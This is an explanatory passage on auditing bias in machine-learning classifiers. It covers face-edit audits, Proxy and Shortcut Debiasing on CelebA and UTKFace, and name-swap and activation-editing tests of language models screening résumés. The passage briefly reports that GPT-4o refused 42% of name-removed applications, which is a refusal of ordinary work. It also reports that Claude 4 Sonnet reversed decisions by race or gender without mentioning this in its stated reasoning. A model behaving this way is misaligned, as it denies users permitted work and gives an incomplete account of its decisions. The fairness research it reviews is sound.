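Their work also supports the idea that attributes like G account for part of the difference between groups. Gemini's salary guesses for women and men differed less on these edited faces than on an earlier benchmark of ordinary photographs, where clothing and background also vary. On a measure of how far each group's answers depart from the overall pattern, women scored 4.2 and men 4.7 on the edited faces, compared with 7.5 and 11.7 on the ordinary photographs. The two benchmarks use different pictures, so the comparison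 is only suggestive.

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on the synthetic faces made by Liang and colleagues. Race, sex and age all affected how strongly CLIP associated a face with words such as "friendly". But changing the smile had a larger effect than changing the age, and lighting mattered about as much as age. If expression or lighting varies with sex in an audit, the auditor could easily mistake its effect for an effect of sex.

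The face audit also lacks a placebo, such as the background edit suggested in the previous section. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows why one is needed. The study lightened or darkened the skin in 54 synthetic images and 210 real photographs, then ran them through programs that score picture quality. One widely used scorer, LAION-Aesthetics, strongly favored darker skin on the synthetic faces and slightly favored lighter skin on the real ones. The main effect on the real photographs, though, was that scores fell whether the skin was lightened or darkened, and changing the brightness of everything except the skin lowered them by a similar amount. Some of the 10.26% disparity on CelebA could likewise be a reaction to the editing itself.

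The same caution applies to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026). It found consistent race and gender differences in how models score matched sets of faces, but acknowledges that its images are not strict counterfactuals.

The face audit also covers only one attribute, perceived sex, with only two values. Chen and colleagues added androgynous faces in a small pilot. The models' answers about education were almost the same for these faces as for women's faces. For salary, the difference between men's and androgynous faces was clearer than the difference between men's and women's, so a test with two categories would have missed the larger effect.

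These later audits test finished models, so none of them repeats the experiment of training on edited pairs and measuring the group gap. Anyone who repeats it should also check that the audit can distinguish a classifier that relies on sex from one that does not. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, ran a similar check with pictures of skin lesions. They trained 16 classifiers to detect a known feature, using images matched on the other features, and 18 more on shuffled labels, which had no real relation to the images. Their edits identified the right feature in all 16. But the classifiers trained on shuffled labels also gave statistically significant responses, and only the standardised effect size distinguished the two kinds.

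An earlier version of the test failed because the images chosen to differ in one feature differed even more in others. For faces, a researcher could train one smile classifier on photographs where only women smile, and another on photographs where smiling is equally common among women and men, and among people with long and short hair. If CelebA-CF or a similar set of edits showed about the same disparity for both classifiers, its other results would mean little.

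## Attaching an artificial proxy to an image classifier

Clues to a person's sex appear all over a face, so a tester cannot easily change them without changing other features. Zhang and colleagues attach an artificial proxy, a list of numbers that encodes the person's sex, to the unedited photograph. They train a classifier on the photograph and the numbers together. At prediction time, they give everyone the same neutral numbers. If the classifier has learned to rely on the attached numbers and not the face for information about sex, this should remove the influence of sex on its predictions.

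They called the method Proxy Debiasing. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Shortcut for Debiasing*, renamed it Shortcut Debiasing and added a theoretical argument. The method resembles the court model that includes race in training and then sets race to its average. But a regression's inputs are fixed, while a neural network also learns what to extract from the photograph, so the method works only if the network stops extracting sex, or at least stops using it.

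### Training with the vector and predicting without it

An image classifier's encoder is everything before the final layer, and it turns a photograph into a list of features. The basic version of the method has four steps.

1. Run the photograph through the encoder.
2. Join the features to a vector of 100 numbers, all zeros for one sex and all ones for the other.
3. Train the encoder and the final layer together to predict the label from the joined list.
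4. To classify a new photograph, attach a vector of 0.5s, whoever is in the picture.

The vector is a deliberate version of the shortcuts described in the previous section. A block of identical numbers is about the easiest pattern to learn, so if information about a person's sex improves a network's predictions, the network might extract it from the vector instead of the face.

Many earlier methods try to remove sex from the features instead. In adversarial training, for example, a second network tries to predict sex from the features, and the classifier is penalized when it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and removing sex conflict. Sex helps to predict the label in biased data, so training for accuracy keeps restoring the information that the penalty removes. With the attached vector, the classifier can use sex during training, and the developer can withdraw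 it afterwards.

### The formula behind the mean vector

Blond hair is more common among the women in CelebA than among the men, so the classifier can treat the vector as evidence about hair colour. To remove that influence, Zhang and colleagues use Pearl's backdoor adjustment, a formula for estimating the effect of one variable when another is associated with it and also affects the outcome. Write X_Y for the visible evidence of the true label and pₐ for the vector attached to group a. The adjusted prediction is

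P(Ŷ = 1 | do(X_Y)) = Σₐ P(Ŷ = 1 | X_Y, pₐ) P(A = a)

This averages the predictions with each group's vector, weighted by group size. As an earlier section explained, Zhang and colleagues replace it with a single prediction at the mean, which can give a different answer:

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(X_Y)) ≈ P(Ŷ = 1 | X_Y, E[p])

A vector of 0.5s also gives the two sexes equal weight, which agrees with the formula only if they are equally common.

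The more serious difficulty is that nobody can give the classifier only X_Y, the evidence about hair colour. The classifier receives the whole photograph, which also reveals the person's sex. The adjustment removes the influence of the attached vector but not that of the face, so it produces a fair prediction only if the classifier already ignores the clues to sex in the face.

### Counter@P and the first test

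To find out how much a classifier uses the vector, Zhang and colleagues switch it between the two groups and leave the photograph unchanged. Counter@P is the average absolute change in the predicted probability of the true label:

Counter@P = average of |P(Ŷ = y | x, p_male) − P(Ŷ = y | x, p_female)|

The Proxy Debiasing paper first tested the basic method on two CelebA labels, with the results shown below. The test set has equal numbers of each combination of sex and label, so blond men count as much as any other group. The equalized-odds gap here is the average of the gaps for the two values of the true label, whereas the face audit in the previous section used the larger of the two.

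| Label | Training | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap (points) | Counter@P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Ordinary | 78.76% | 40.82 | |
| Blond hair | With vector | 91.53% | 10.09 | 0.26 |
| Attractive | Ordinary | 76.71% | 26.09 | |
| Attractive | With vector | 77.25% | 24.06 | 0.01 |

For blond hair, switching the vector moved the prediction by an average of 26 percentage points, and attaching it in training had removed three quarters of the gap. For attractiveness, switching the vector moved the prediction by only one point, and the gap barely narrowed. (The Shortcut Debiasing paper gives nearly the same figures. The largest difference is in the ordinary gap for attractiveness, which it puts at 26.24.)

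Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attractiveness classifier ignored the vector and continued to infer sex from the face. This is the natural explanation, and it shows that Counter@P would be a misleading measure of reliance on sex. An auditor who used it that way would clear the attractiveness classifier, which has a gap of 24 points, and object to the blond-hair classifier, whose gap is less than half as large. The finished classifiers also receive the mean vector for everyone, rather than a male or female one, so their final predictions cannot vary with the vector.

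One likely reason for the difference is that the vector is the same for every woman, so it cannot help predict which women are labeled attractive. Makeup does help if annotators more often call women attractive when they wear it. Training then encourages the encoder to detect makeup with or without the vector, and makeup is also a good predictor of sex.

Counter@P can also be low because a classifier's predicted probabilities are already close to 0 or 1. Suppose that switching the vector raises the log-odds by 3. For the same weight on the vector, the probability rises by 64 percentage points if the log-odds go from −1.5 to 1.5, but by only one point if they go from 4.5 to 7.5.

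### Rewarding the classifier for using the vector

The network did not always learn to use the vector, so Zhang and colleagues developed an "active" version that pushes it to do so. In this version, the numbers in each group's vector are adjustable, and training alternates between two steps.

1. Update the network to predict the label from the photograph and the vector, as before.
2. Update the vectors and the final layer to make the vector matter more.

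The added step compares a person's own vector with an anchor, a fixed list of numbers chosen at random before training. For each possible label c, the importance of the vector is

α_c = logit_c(x, pₐ) − logit_c(x, anchor)

and training maximises

exp(α_y) / Σ_c exp(α_c)

where y is the true label. If replacing the anchor with a woman's own vector raises the logit for her true label by 2 and lowers the other by 1, the result is about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. The objective therefore rewards dependence on the vector only when the vector points towards the right label. At prediction, everyone gets the mean of the learned vectors.

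A random anchor is a poor reference for measuring reliance, but it does less harm here. If the final layer is linear, the anchor adds the same constant for everyone, and the network can adjust for that.

### Results on CelebA and UTKFace

The two papers test different combinations of labels and protected attributes on CelebA. The table shows the equalized-odds gap in points, and the last column gives the best result among the competing methods.

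| Paper | Label | Protected attribute | Ordinary | Active version | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy Debiasing | Attractive | Sex | 26.24 | 7.33 | 11.56 |
| Proxy Debiasing | Blond hair | Sex | 40.82 | 4.97 | 7.76 |
| Proxy Debiasing | Big nose | Sex | 23.93 | 2.56 | 15.89 |
| Proxy Debiasing | Attractive | Age | 20.52 | 14.31 | 10.48 |
| Proxy Debiasing | Blond hair | Age | 4.05 | 3.62 | 3.74 |
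| Proxy Debiasing | Big nose | Age | 18.49 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| Shortcut Debiasing | Attractive | Sex | 26.24 | 5.18 | 9.86 |
| Shortcut Debiasing | Blond hair | Sex | 40.82 | 4.97 | 7.76 |
| Shortcut Debiasing | Big nose | Age | 17.78 | 5.38 | 5.88 |
| Shortcut Debiasing | Pale skin | Age | 14.07 | 1.23 | 1.18 |

The competing methods in both papers include adversarial training and a method that trains a separate final classifier for each group. The later paper also includes a contrastive method that pulls together the features of people with the same label but different protected attributes.

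In the Proxy Debiasing paper, the average gap falls from 22.34 to 6.36 points, and accuracy on the balanced test set rises from 78.05% to 81.43%. In the Shortcut Debiasing paper, the gap falls from 24.72 to 4.19 points, and balanced accuracy rises from 79.74% to 85.23%. The later paper drops the task with the weakest result, attractiveness with age as the protected attribute, so its better averages are not evidence that the method improved. The later paper also reports accuracy on a test set with the same imbalances as the training data, where the method makes almost no difference (86.01% before and 85.86% after).

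UTKFace contains about 20,000 face photographs labeled by age, sex and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues removed some training photographs to make sex and ethnicity strongly correlated. Both papers report that the gap between ethnic groups in predicting sex fell from 15.70 to 0.96 points. The Proxy Debiasing paper also reports that the gap fell from 24.14 to 0.99 points when the two attributes were swapped. Training a separate final classifier for each group did nearly as well, with gaps of 1.62 and 2.50 points, while adversarial training widened both gaps.

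A developer can attach two vectors to remove two biases at once. Proxy Debiasing did this with a classifier that predicts attractiveness, which then had a gap of 3.73 points between the sexes, a gap of 14.57 points between age groups, and an accuracy of 77.84%. An adversarial classifier trained against both biases had a gap of 48.28 points between the sexes, and its accuracy fell to 64.21%.

### What a high Counter@P leaves open

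Counter@P was higher and the gaps were smaller with the active version than with the basic one in every CelebA task that the two papers compared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more a classifier depends on the vector, the less it depends on the real clues to sex or age. The smaller gaps are good evidence that the method works, but the rise in Counter@P adds little evidence because the active version trains the classifier to depend on the vector. Counter@P also rose for attractiveness with age as the protected attribute, where 14.31 points of the original 20.52-point gap remained.

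In principle, a classifier can depend heavily on both the face and the vector. Suppose that a face reveals sex perfectly, and that among people whose photographs give no other evidence about the label, 82% of women and 18% of men have it. The log-odds are then 1.5 for women and −1.5 for men, so an accurate classifier has to give women log-odds that are 3 higher. It can get that difference from the face, the vector or a mixture of the two.

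| Difference from the face | Difference from the vector | Counter@P | Prediction for women with mean vector | Prediction for men with mean vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 68% | 32% |
| 0 | 3 | 0.64 | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 6 | 0.81 | 18% | 82% |

All four classifiers make the same predictions in training, where each person has the right vector, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. Only the third is fair when everyone has the mean vector. The fourth has the highest Counter@P, but it relies on the face as much as the first does, in the opposite direction. The vector made too large a difference, so the classifier learned to use the face to correct for this.

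The added objective could encourage this kind of overshoot. Suppose that 5% of the men in the training data are blond, and that switching from the anchor to the male vector has the same effect for every man. If q is the value that the objective's formula gives for "blond", the average reward across men is

0.05q + 0.95(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0. The objective, as both papers print it, therefore pushes the male vector ever further towards "not blond". If training maximised the logarithm of the same formula, the best q would be 0.05, the true share. The software may well use the logarithm, as most training code does. The small gaps in the results also rule out a large overshoot, at least on those tasks. But the equalized-odds gap has no sign, so it does not show which group the remaining bias favours.

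Zhang and colleagues plot the trained network's features in two dimensions to show that it represents the faces of men and women more similarly. The sexes form visible clusters under ordinary training and overlap under the active version. The plot discards most of the information in the features, so sex could still be easy to decode from them. As with race in chest X-rays, decoding would show only that the features contain the information, not that the classifier uses it. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would keep the mean vector fixed, edit the face and check whether the prediction changes.

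### What the Bayesian argument assumes

The Shortcut Debiasing paper argues from Bayes' theorem that the active version makes a classifier learn about the protected attribute only from the vector. For a yes-or-no label, the argument amounts to splitting the log-odds into two parts:

log-odds of Y given x and a = log [P(x | Y = 1, a) / P(x | Y = 0, a)] + log-odds of Y given a

The first part is the evidence in the photograph. The second depends only on how common the label is in the person's group, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as the source of the bias. They want the vector to supply exactly the second part.

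Suppose that 5% of men and 25% of women are blond, and that a photograph is 20 times as likely if the person is blond as if they are not. The correct probability of being blond is then 51% for a man and 87% for a woman. If the vectors supply the difference between the groups, giving everyone the mean vector changes both predictions to 73%. This is the intended result, and it follows if the classifier fits the training data exactly and the vector supplies the right amount, because the face can then contribute only the evidence about hair colour.

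Bayes' theorem doesn't make a network get its information about the protected attribute from the vector instead of the photograph. The argument starts by setting P(y | x) equal to P(y | x, a), because the photograph already carries that information. A classifier can therefore fit the data just as well while ignoring the vector, as the basic attractiveness classifier seems to have done. The added objective has to make the classifier rely on the vector for this information, and by the right amount.

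The evidence in the photograph can also depend on sex, since the variable a appears in its formula. Men usually have shorter hair, which shows less of its colour, so the same small patch of yellow could be stronger evidence of blondness in a man than in a woman. A classifier that weighed this evidence correctly would still be using the person's sex.

Finally, the argument assumes that a fair dataset would differ from the biased one only in how often each combination of label and group occurs. This is reasonable for hair colour, where a fairer dataset would contain more blond men. It is much less plausible for attractiveness, because annotators may judge men and women by different standards, and adding more photographs of men they call attractive would not change those standards.

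### Later tests and alternatives

In *Marginal Debiased Network for Fair Visual Recognition*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) later reran the active version and compared it with their own method, which requires the classifier to be more confident in its predictions for underrepresented combinations of label and group. The table gives some of the equalized-odds gaps they measured for the active version.

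| Dataset | Label | Protected attribute | Ordinary | Active version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Attractive | Sex | 20.63 | 6.65 |
| CelebA | Attractive | Age | 22.12 | 17.65 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | 34.36 | 4.30 |
| UTKFace | Sex | Age | 52.91 | 32.87 |

This independent test reproduced both the large reduction for sex on CelebA and the weak result for attractiveness and age. Age may be harder because the vector has only two values, "young" and "not young", while a face shows much finer differences in age that also help to predict the label. The method proposed by the researchers who ran the test had smaller gaps than the active version in all four rows, though not in every task they tested.

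*Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also attaches a vector for each group during training, but it uses fixed vectors that are as far apart in direction as possible and attaches all zeros at prediction. The group vectors add up to zero, so the zero vector is again the mean. According to the paper, a network may still rely on the easy clues in an image even when it has the vector. To discourage this, the method also trains the classifier to identify the group from the change in its output when the vector replaces the zeros. Random vectors did much worse than the chosen ones.

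In one of its tests, almost all the young people in the training photographs were women and almost all the older people were men. The classifiers then had to judge the age of young men and older women. When young men and older women made up 0.5% of the training data, classifiers trained the ordinary way were right 53.27% of the time, those trained with Shortcut Debiasing 65.60%, and those trained with the new method 73.60%. On photographs of six activities, such as climbing and diving, where the activity can be guessed from the background, Shortcut Debiasing did slightly worse than ordinary training.

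In *Inference-Time Rule Eraser* (Zhang, Lu and Sang, 2024), two of the original researchers also tried correcting a finished classifier without attaching anything to its inputs. Their method starts from the same Bayesian split and subtracts the group-dependent part from the classifier's output. To estimate that part, it averages the log outputs for two people of the same sex with opposite labels. With the figures above, the log-odds are about 0.05 for a blond man whose photograph favours blond hair by 20 to 1, and −5.94 for a dark-haired man whose photograph favours dark hair equally strongly. The evidence from the two photographs cancels, leaving an average of −2.94, the log-odds of blond hair among men. A small extra network then learns to predict this quantity from a photograph, so nobody has to record the sex of the people the classifier is used on.

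On CelebA, this reduced the gap between the sexes from 22.06 to 6.24 points for blond hair and from 20.92 to 2.30 for attractiveness. The ordinary blond-hair classifier's gap was only about half as large as in the earlier papers. That classifier used a larger network and less of the training data, so the initial gap depends on such choices, which makes reductions from different papers hard to compare.

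For a few attributes, researchers can check more directly whether a classifier relies on the real visual cue. *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps* (2025) trained smile classifiers on CelebA photographs in which smiling was correlated with wearing a hat or necktie. It used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to a prediction. Debiased classifiers tended to depend less on the region with the hat or tie than an ordinary classifier did. Unlike Counter@P, this method examines the picture itself, but it is better suited to a necktie than to sex, which has no single region in a photograph.

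The benchmarks have changed less than the methods, and *SHaSaM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) still uses CelebA and UTKFace. It reports equalized-odds gaps up to 2.7 points smaller than those of existing methods, achieved by selecting the most difficult training examples, such as people with the same label but a different protected attribute. The figures for Proxy and Shortcut Debiasing are therefore best read as early results on a benchmark where others have since done better.

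### The need for group labels

Proxy and Shortcut Debiasing need a group label for every training photograph, since the label determines which vector to attach. CelebA has such labels, but many datasets do not. Wang, Deng and colleagues, whose own method also requires these labels, say they are unavailable in most practical scenarios. Labeling errors would also make the vector a less reliable indicator of sex. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the face could predict sex better than the vector, and the network could learn to rely on the face again.

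The Rule Eraser needs far fewer labels, and removed more than half of the gap with about 160 labelled photographs. Other methods train without any. *Debiasify* (2024) reports better accuracy on most of its CelebA tasks than a well-known method that uses group labels. For necklaces, its accuracy was 71.14%, compared with 62.89% for the other method. *BiasEdit* (2026) searches for the biases itself. In a version of CelebA where smiling was correlated with being female and young, it identified both attributes. Developers who use these methods still need some photographs with group labels to measure the gap that remains.

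## Changing names and internal representations in language models

Employers now screen job applications with large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions. A model told to answer "yes" or "no" to each applicant is a classifier, so a tester can change only the name on a résumé and see whether the answer changes. If the model's internals are accessible, the tester can instead leave the résumé alone and change the representations the model computes from it.

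### Swapping names on résumés

The first test copies Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, in which White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because callbacks were rare, the gap was only about 3.2 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design with 14 language models and about 6,000 real job postings. Each posting had four pairs of fictitious applicants, and the two applicants in a pair differed only in their names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

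GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. That is slightly more than the 1.6 points Kline, Rose and Walters found among large American employers in 2022. The 13 later models either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points.

Changes in opposite directions cancel out in these averages. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%. It accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 of them and only the Black-named one in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Every later model gave different answers in at least 547 pairs (2.3%), even if its average gap was close to zero. Some of these changes may be unrelated to race, since replacing Emily with Anne could also change an answer. A tester can measure how often that happens by also swapping names within each racial group.

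### What else a name signals

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that names also convey education, income and citizenship, and that "Mrs." conveys marital status. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once as a senior expert. For every model in both roles, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

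But the male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their name lines. A man might be described as "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman as "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate these cues, the researchers combined each name line with each set of descriptions for 300 of the résumés. The table shows the effect on the regular recruiter's salary estimates.

| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
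|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the descriptions account for the whole gap. Including them in a test of sex discrimination raises the same question as including makeup in an edited photograph. People describe women in warmer terms in letters of recommendation, but a tester who wants to measure the effect of the name should hold the descriptions fixed.

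The racial comparisons are harder to interpret because the affiliations listed in the profiles also differed by group. When the researchers asked four models which group a full profile suggested, the models identified the White versions as White only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell. Comparing the Black and White versions therefore partly means comparing a clear racial signal with almost none.

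Random variation can also look like an effect of the name. In a small check with GPT-4o-mini, the top-five job recommendations for male and female versions of a prompt had an overlap of 0.527, where 1 means identical lists. Two answers to exactly the same prompt had about the same overlap, 0.517.

### How the question changes the answer

A model can favour women on one question and men on another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 on 120 résumés. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet most recommended lower pay for women. The salary gap in favour of men that Keita and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence of whom a model would interview.

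In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Japanese. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and varied the first name using 12 pairs of male and female names, always with the surname Sato. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard names and gender made no significant difference. Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect, which the researchers take as evidence that the name is the main source of information about gender. But only the name differed between the versions, so removing it made the applications identical and the effect had to disappear. A real résumé might still reveal gender without a name, for example by mentioning a women's society. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the applications with names removed.

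Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and human preferences, a stage often called alignment training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines how this stage affects models' hiring decisions. The résumés stated sex, race and disability directly, which avoids the ambiguity of names but is less like a real application. Models chose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations. After alignment training, they chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more often than white ones, and disabled applicants 6% less often than others.

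In ten comparisons of the same model before and after this training, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by 396% and 413%, and the disability penalty grew by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the original effects were tiny. For example, the advantage for women rose from about 2.6% to 13.5%. The training also increased the weight the models gave every qualification by 235% to 352%, because they had barely responded to qualifications before. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantages for women and Black applicants grew by 10% to 53%, and the disability penalty shrank. Much of the amplification may therefore come from the models learning to respond to résumés at all, although the larger effects on who gets hired are real.

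The wording around the résumé also affects the results. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found almost no gaps in interview rates with short prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across the models and settings they tested, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants.

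Asking three commercial models to explain their reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but race and gender never appeared in its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found similar but smaller unmentioned effects, of 3% to 5%, in an automated search of the same résumés.

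### Moving activations to a midpoint

A tester has to find a model's internal representation of race before changing it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. The list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to concepts. The projection of a point onto a direction measures how far the point lies along that direction.

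Karvonen and Marks used a method called affine concept editing. It works as follows at each layer.

1. Run the model on texts about people of two races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by its usual standard deviation, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the race direction, u.
3. Project both group averages onto u, and call the midpoint between the projections b.
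4. When the model reads a new résumé, replace each activation v with

v − (v · u − b)u

This sets the projection to b and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If the group averages project to 3 and −1, the midpoint b is 1. An activation that projects to 2.6 moves down by 1.6, and one that projects to −0.4 moves up by 1.4, so both end at 1. The race direction is the proxy here, and the midpoint is its reference value. When the researchers used zero as the reference value instead, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

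The researchers made this edit for race and gender together, at every token and layer, in four models with downloadable weights. Gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial decision scenarios but also worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that the models represent race and gender similarly in both settings.

They also removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges, while Georgetown and Emory have mostly white students. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and editing the activations greatly reduced the gap. A college also signals prestige and region, and Morehouse is a men's college, so the original gap could have had several causes. The best evidence that race was involved is that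 a direction learned without any college names removed most of the gap. Social class remains a possible explanation, because the names used to find the direction may also signal class.

### Costs and side effects of the edit

The table shows each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and its average interview rate in the realistic setting.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
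|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss of general ability was small except in Gemma-3 12B, whose interview rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain the whole 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising white applicants to the Black applicants' rate would raise the average by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6, for a total of 12. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

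One possible reason is that the race direction also encodes other information. The edit gives every token the same projection, so it erases everything that varies along that direction. Its other content depends on the texts used to find it. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) finds its race direction by comparing sentences in African American Language and White Mainstream English, then moves a model's activations along it in small steps to see how decisions change. If a decision changes, it might depend on race, writing style or both.

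Gender is hard to separate from occupation for the same reason. *MANCE* (2026) tried to erase gender from the representations of 13 language models without damaging other information, such as people's professions. When it allowed at most 1 point of damage, it reduced predictions of gender to chance in only three models. When it allowed 5 points, it did so in 12.

The edit can also remove too little. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted activations, can detect race unless both groups have the same average activations. The edit generally doesn't make these averages equal, because step 2 divides by the standard deviations. Suppose there are only two activations, the group averages differ by 4 on the first and 2 on the second, and the standard deviations are 4 and 1. The race direction then points along (1, 2) instead of (4, 2). After the edit, the averages still differ by 2.4 and −1.2,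 so a new classifier could tell the groups apart. Small gaps in interview rates therefore show that the names no longer affect the model's decisions much, but its activations may still encode race.

Even giving both groups the same average activation would stop only linear classifiers from predicting the group. In *MUtE*, Saillenfest (2026) requires the whole distribution of activations to be the same in both groups, and points out that infinitely many edits achieve this. Each edit that keeps as much other information as possible also implies a counterfactual, because it must move a person and their counterpart in the other group to the same point. Suppose that both groups have the same symmetric spread, and that we edit the activation that projects to 2.6 in the group whose average is 3.

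| Edit | 2.6 becomes | Counterpart in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Set everyone to the midpoint | 1 | Any value |
| Shift each group's average to the midpoint | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Shift both groups, and mirror the first around its average | 1.4 | −0.6 |

The last two rows again differ in whether they use the same percentile or the mirror-image percentile, and the activations alone cannot determine which to use. Saillenfest favours something close to the simple shift, because language models often represent a concept as movement in one direction. A shift keeps the differences within each group that the midpoint edit erases, but it requires predicting each applicant's group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that removing too little can create a false sense of protection.

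### Internal differences without different decisions

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for bias in how models represent an applicant's competence. They wrote two sets of sentences, one describing an expert ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and one describing a novice ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They subtracted a model's average activations for the novice set from its average for the expert set to get a direction, and used the projection onto that direction as an expertise score. Adding or subtracting the direction (called steering) changed how often three models agreed to hire applicants for an IT job.

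| Model | Steered towards novice | Not steered | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The researchers then changed the names on 111 résumés to signal different races and sexes. The expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that tests of a model's decisions can underestimate its internal bias.

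This is plausible, but the study is small. A gap of 2 points, about the size of GPT-3.5's in the larger name-swap test, would amount to only about two of the 111 decisions. The expertise score is also a doubtful measure of competence in Llama-3-8B, because rejected applicants often scored higher than accepted ones. For a separate experiment in which users asked work-related questions, the paper's text describes differences in the score by race, but a figure caption says that race and gender made no significant difference.

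A simpler explanation is that yes-or-no answers, like switch rates, don't show every change in the underlying score. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" to an interview are 2.0 with one name and 1.6 with another, so both applicants get one. If an instruction to be more selective lowers both numbers by 1.8, they become 0.2 and −0.2, and only the first applicant gets an interview. This may partly explain why Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with more demanding prompts. A tester who can read the model's probabilities would have seen a difference before the instruction was added (88% against 83%), without looking at any activations.

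Internal and external measures can also agree. Wang and colleagues changed an applicant's stated race, sex or disability and measured how far this moved the activations of one model, Olmo-3-32B, towards choosing that applicant. At the last layer, alignment training shifted this measure by +0.440 for Black applicants, +0.267 for women and −0.083 for disabled applicants. Hiring changed in the same directions. Their measure uses the direction that separates the model's two possible answers, so it is tied much more closely to the decision than an expertise score.

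### When the two tests disagree

If changing the name changes the decision but editing the race direction does not remove the difference, the model may be using information about race that the edit missed. It may also be responding to another feature of the name, such as the social class it suggests or its number of tokens. Swapping names that suggest different classes but the same race would help separate these explanations.

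If steering changes decisions but changing the name does not, the steering may simply have been too strong. Suppose that raising the expertise score by 5 raises the hiring rate by 25 points, but changing the name moves the score by only 0.1. If the effect is proportional, the name should change the hiring rate by half a point, which is too little to detect with 111 résumés. A better test would copy the projection from the model's run on one version of a résumé into its run on the version with the other name. If the projections are 2.6 and 2.2, replacing 2.6 with 2.2 changes the projection by exactly as much as changing the name does.

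For an employer, the name-swap test on the actual prompt gives better evidence, because it measures the decisions applicants would receive. An internal difference is more useful for warning that another prompt might produce a gap. Karvonen and Marks checked whether such warnings work by looking for features related to race or gender in models that had passed the simple test. Models with more of these features seemed to have larger gaps when the prompts were realistic, but they had tested few models and could have analysed the data in many ways, so they drew no firm conclusion. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but got inconsistent results.
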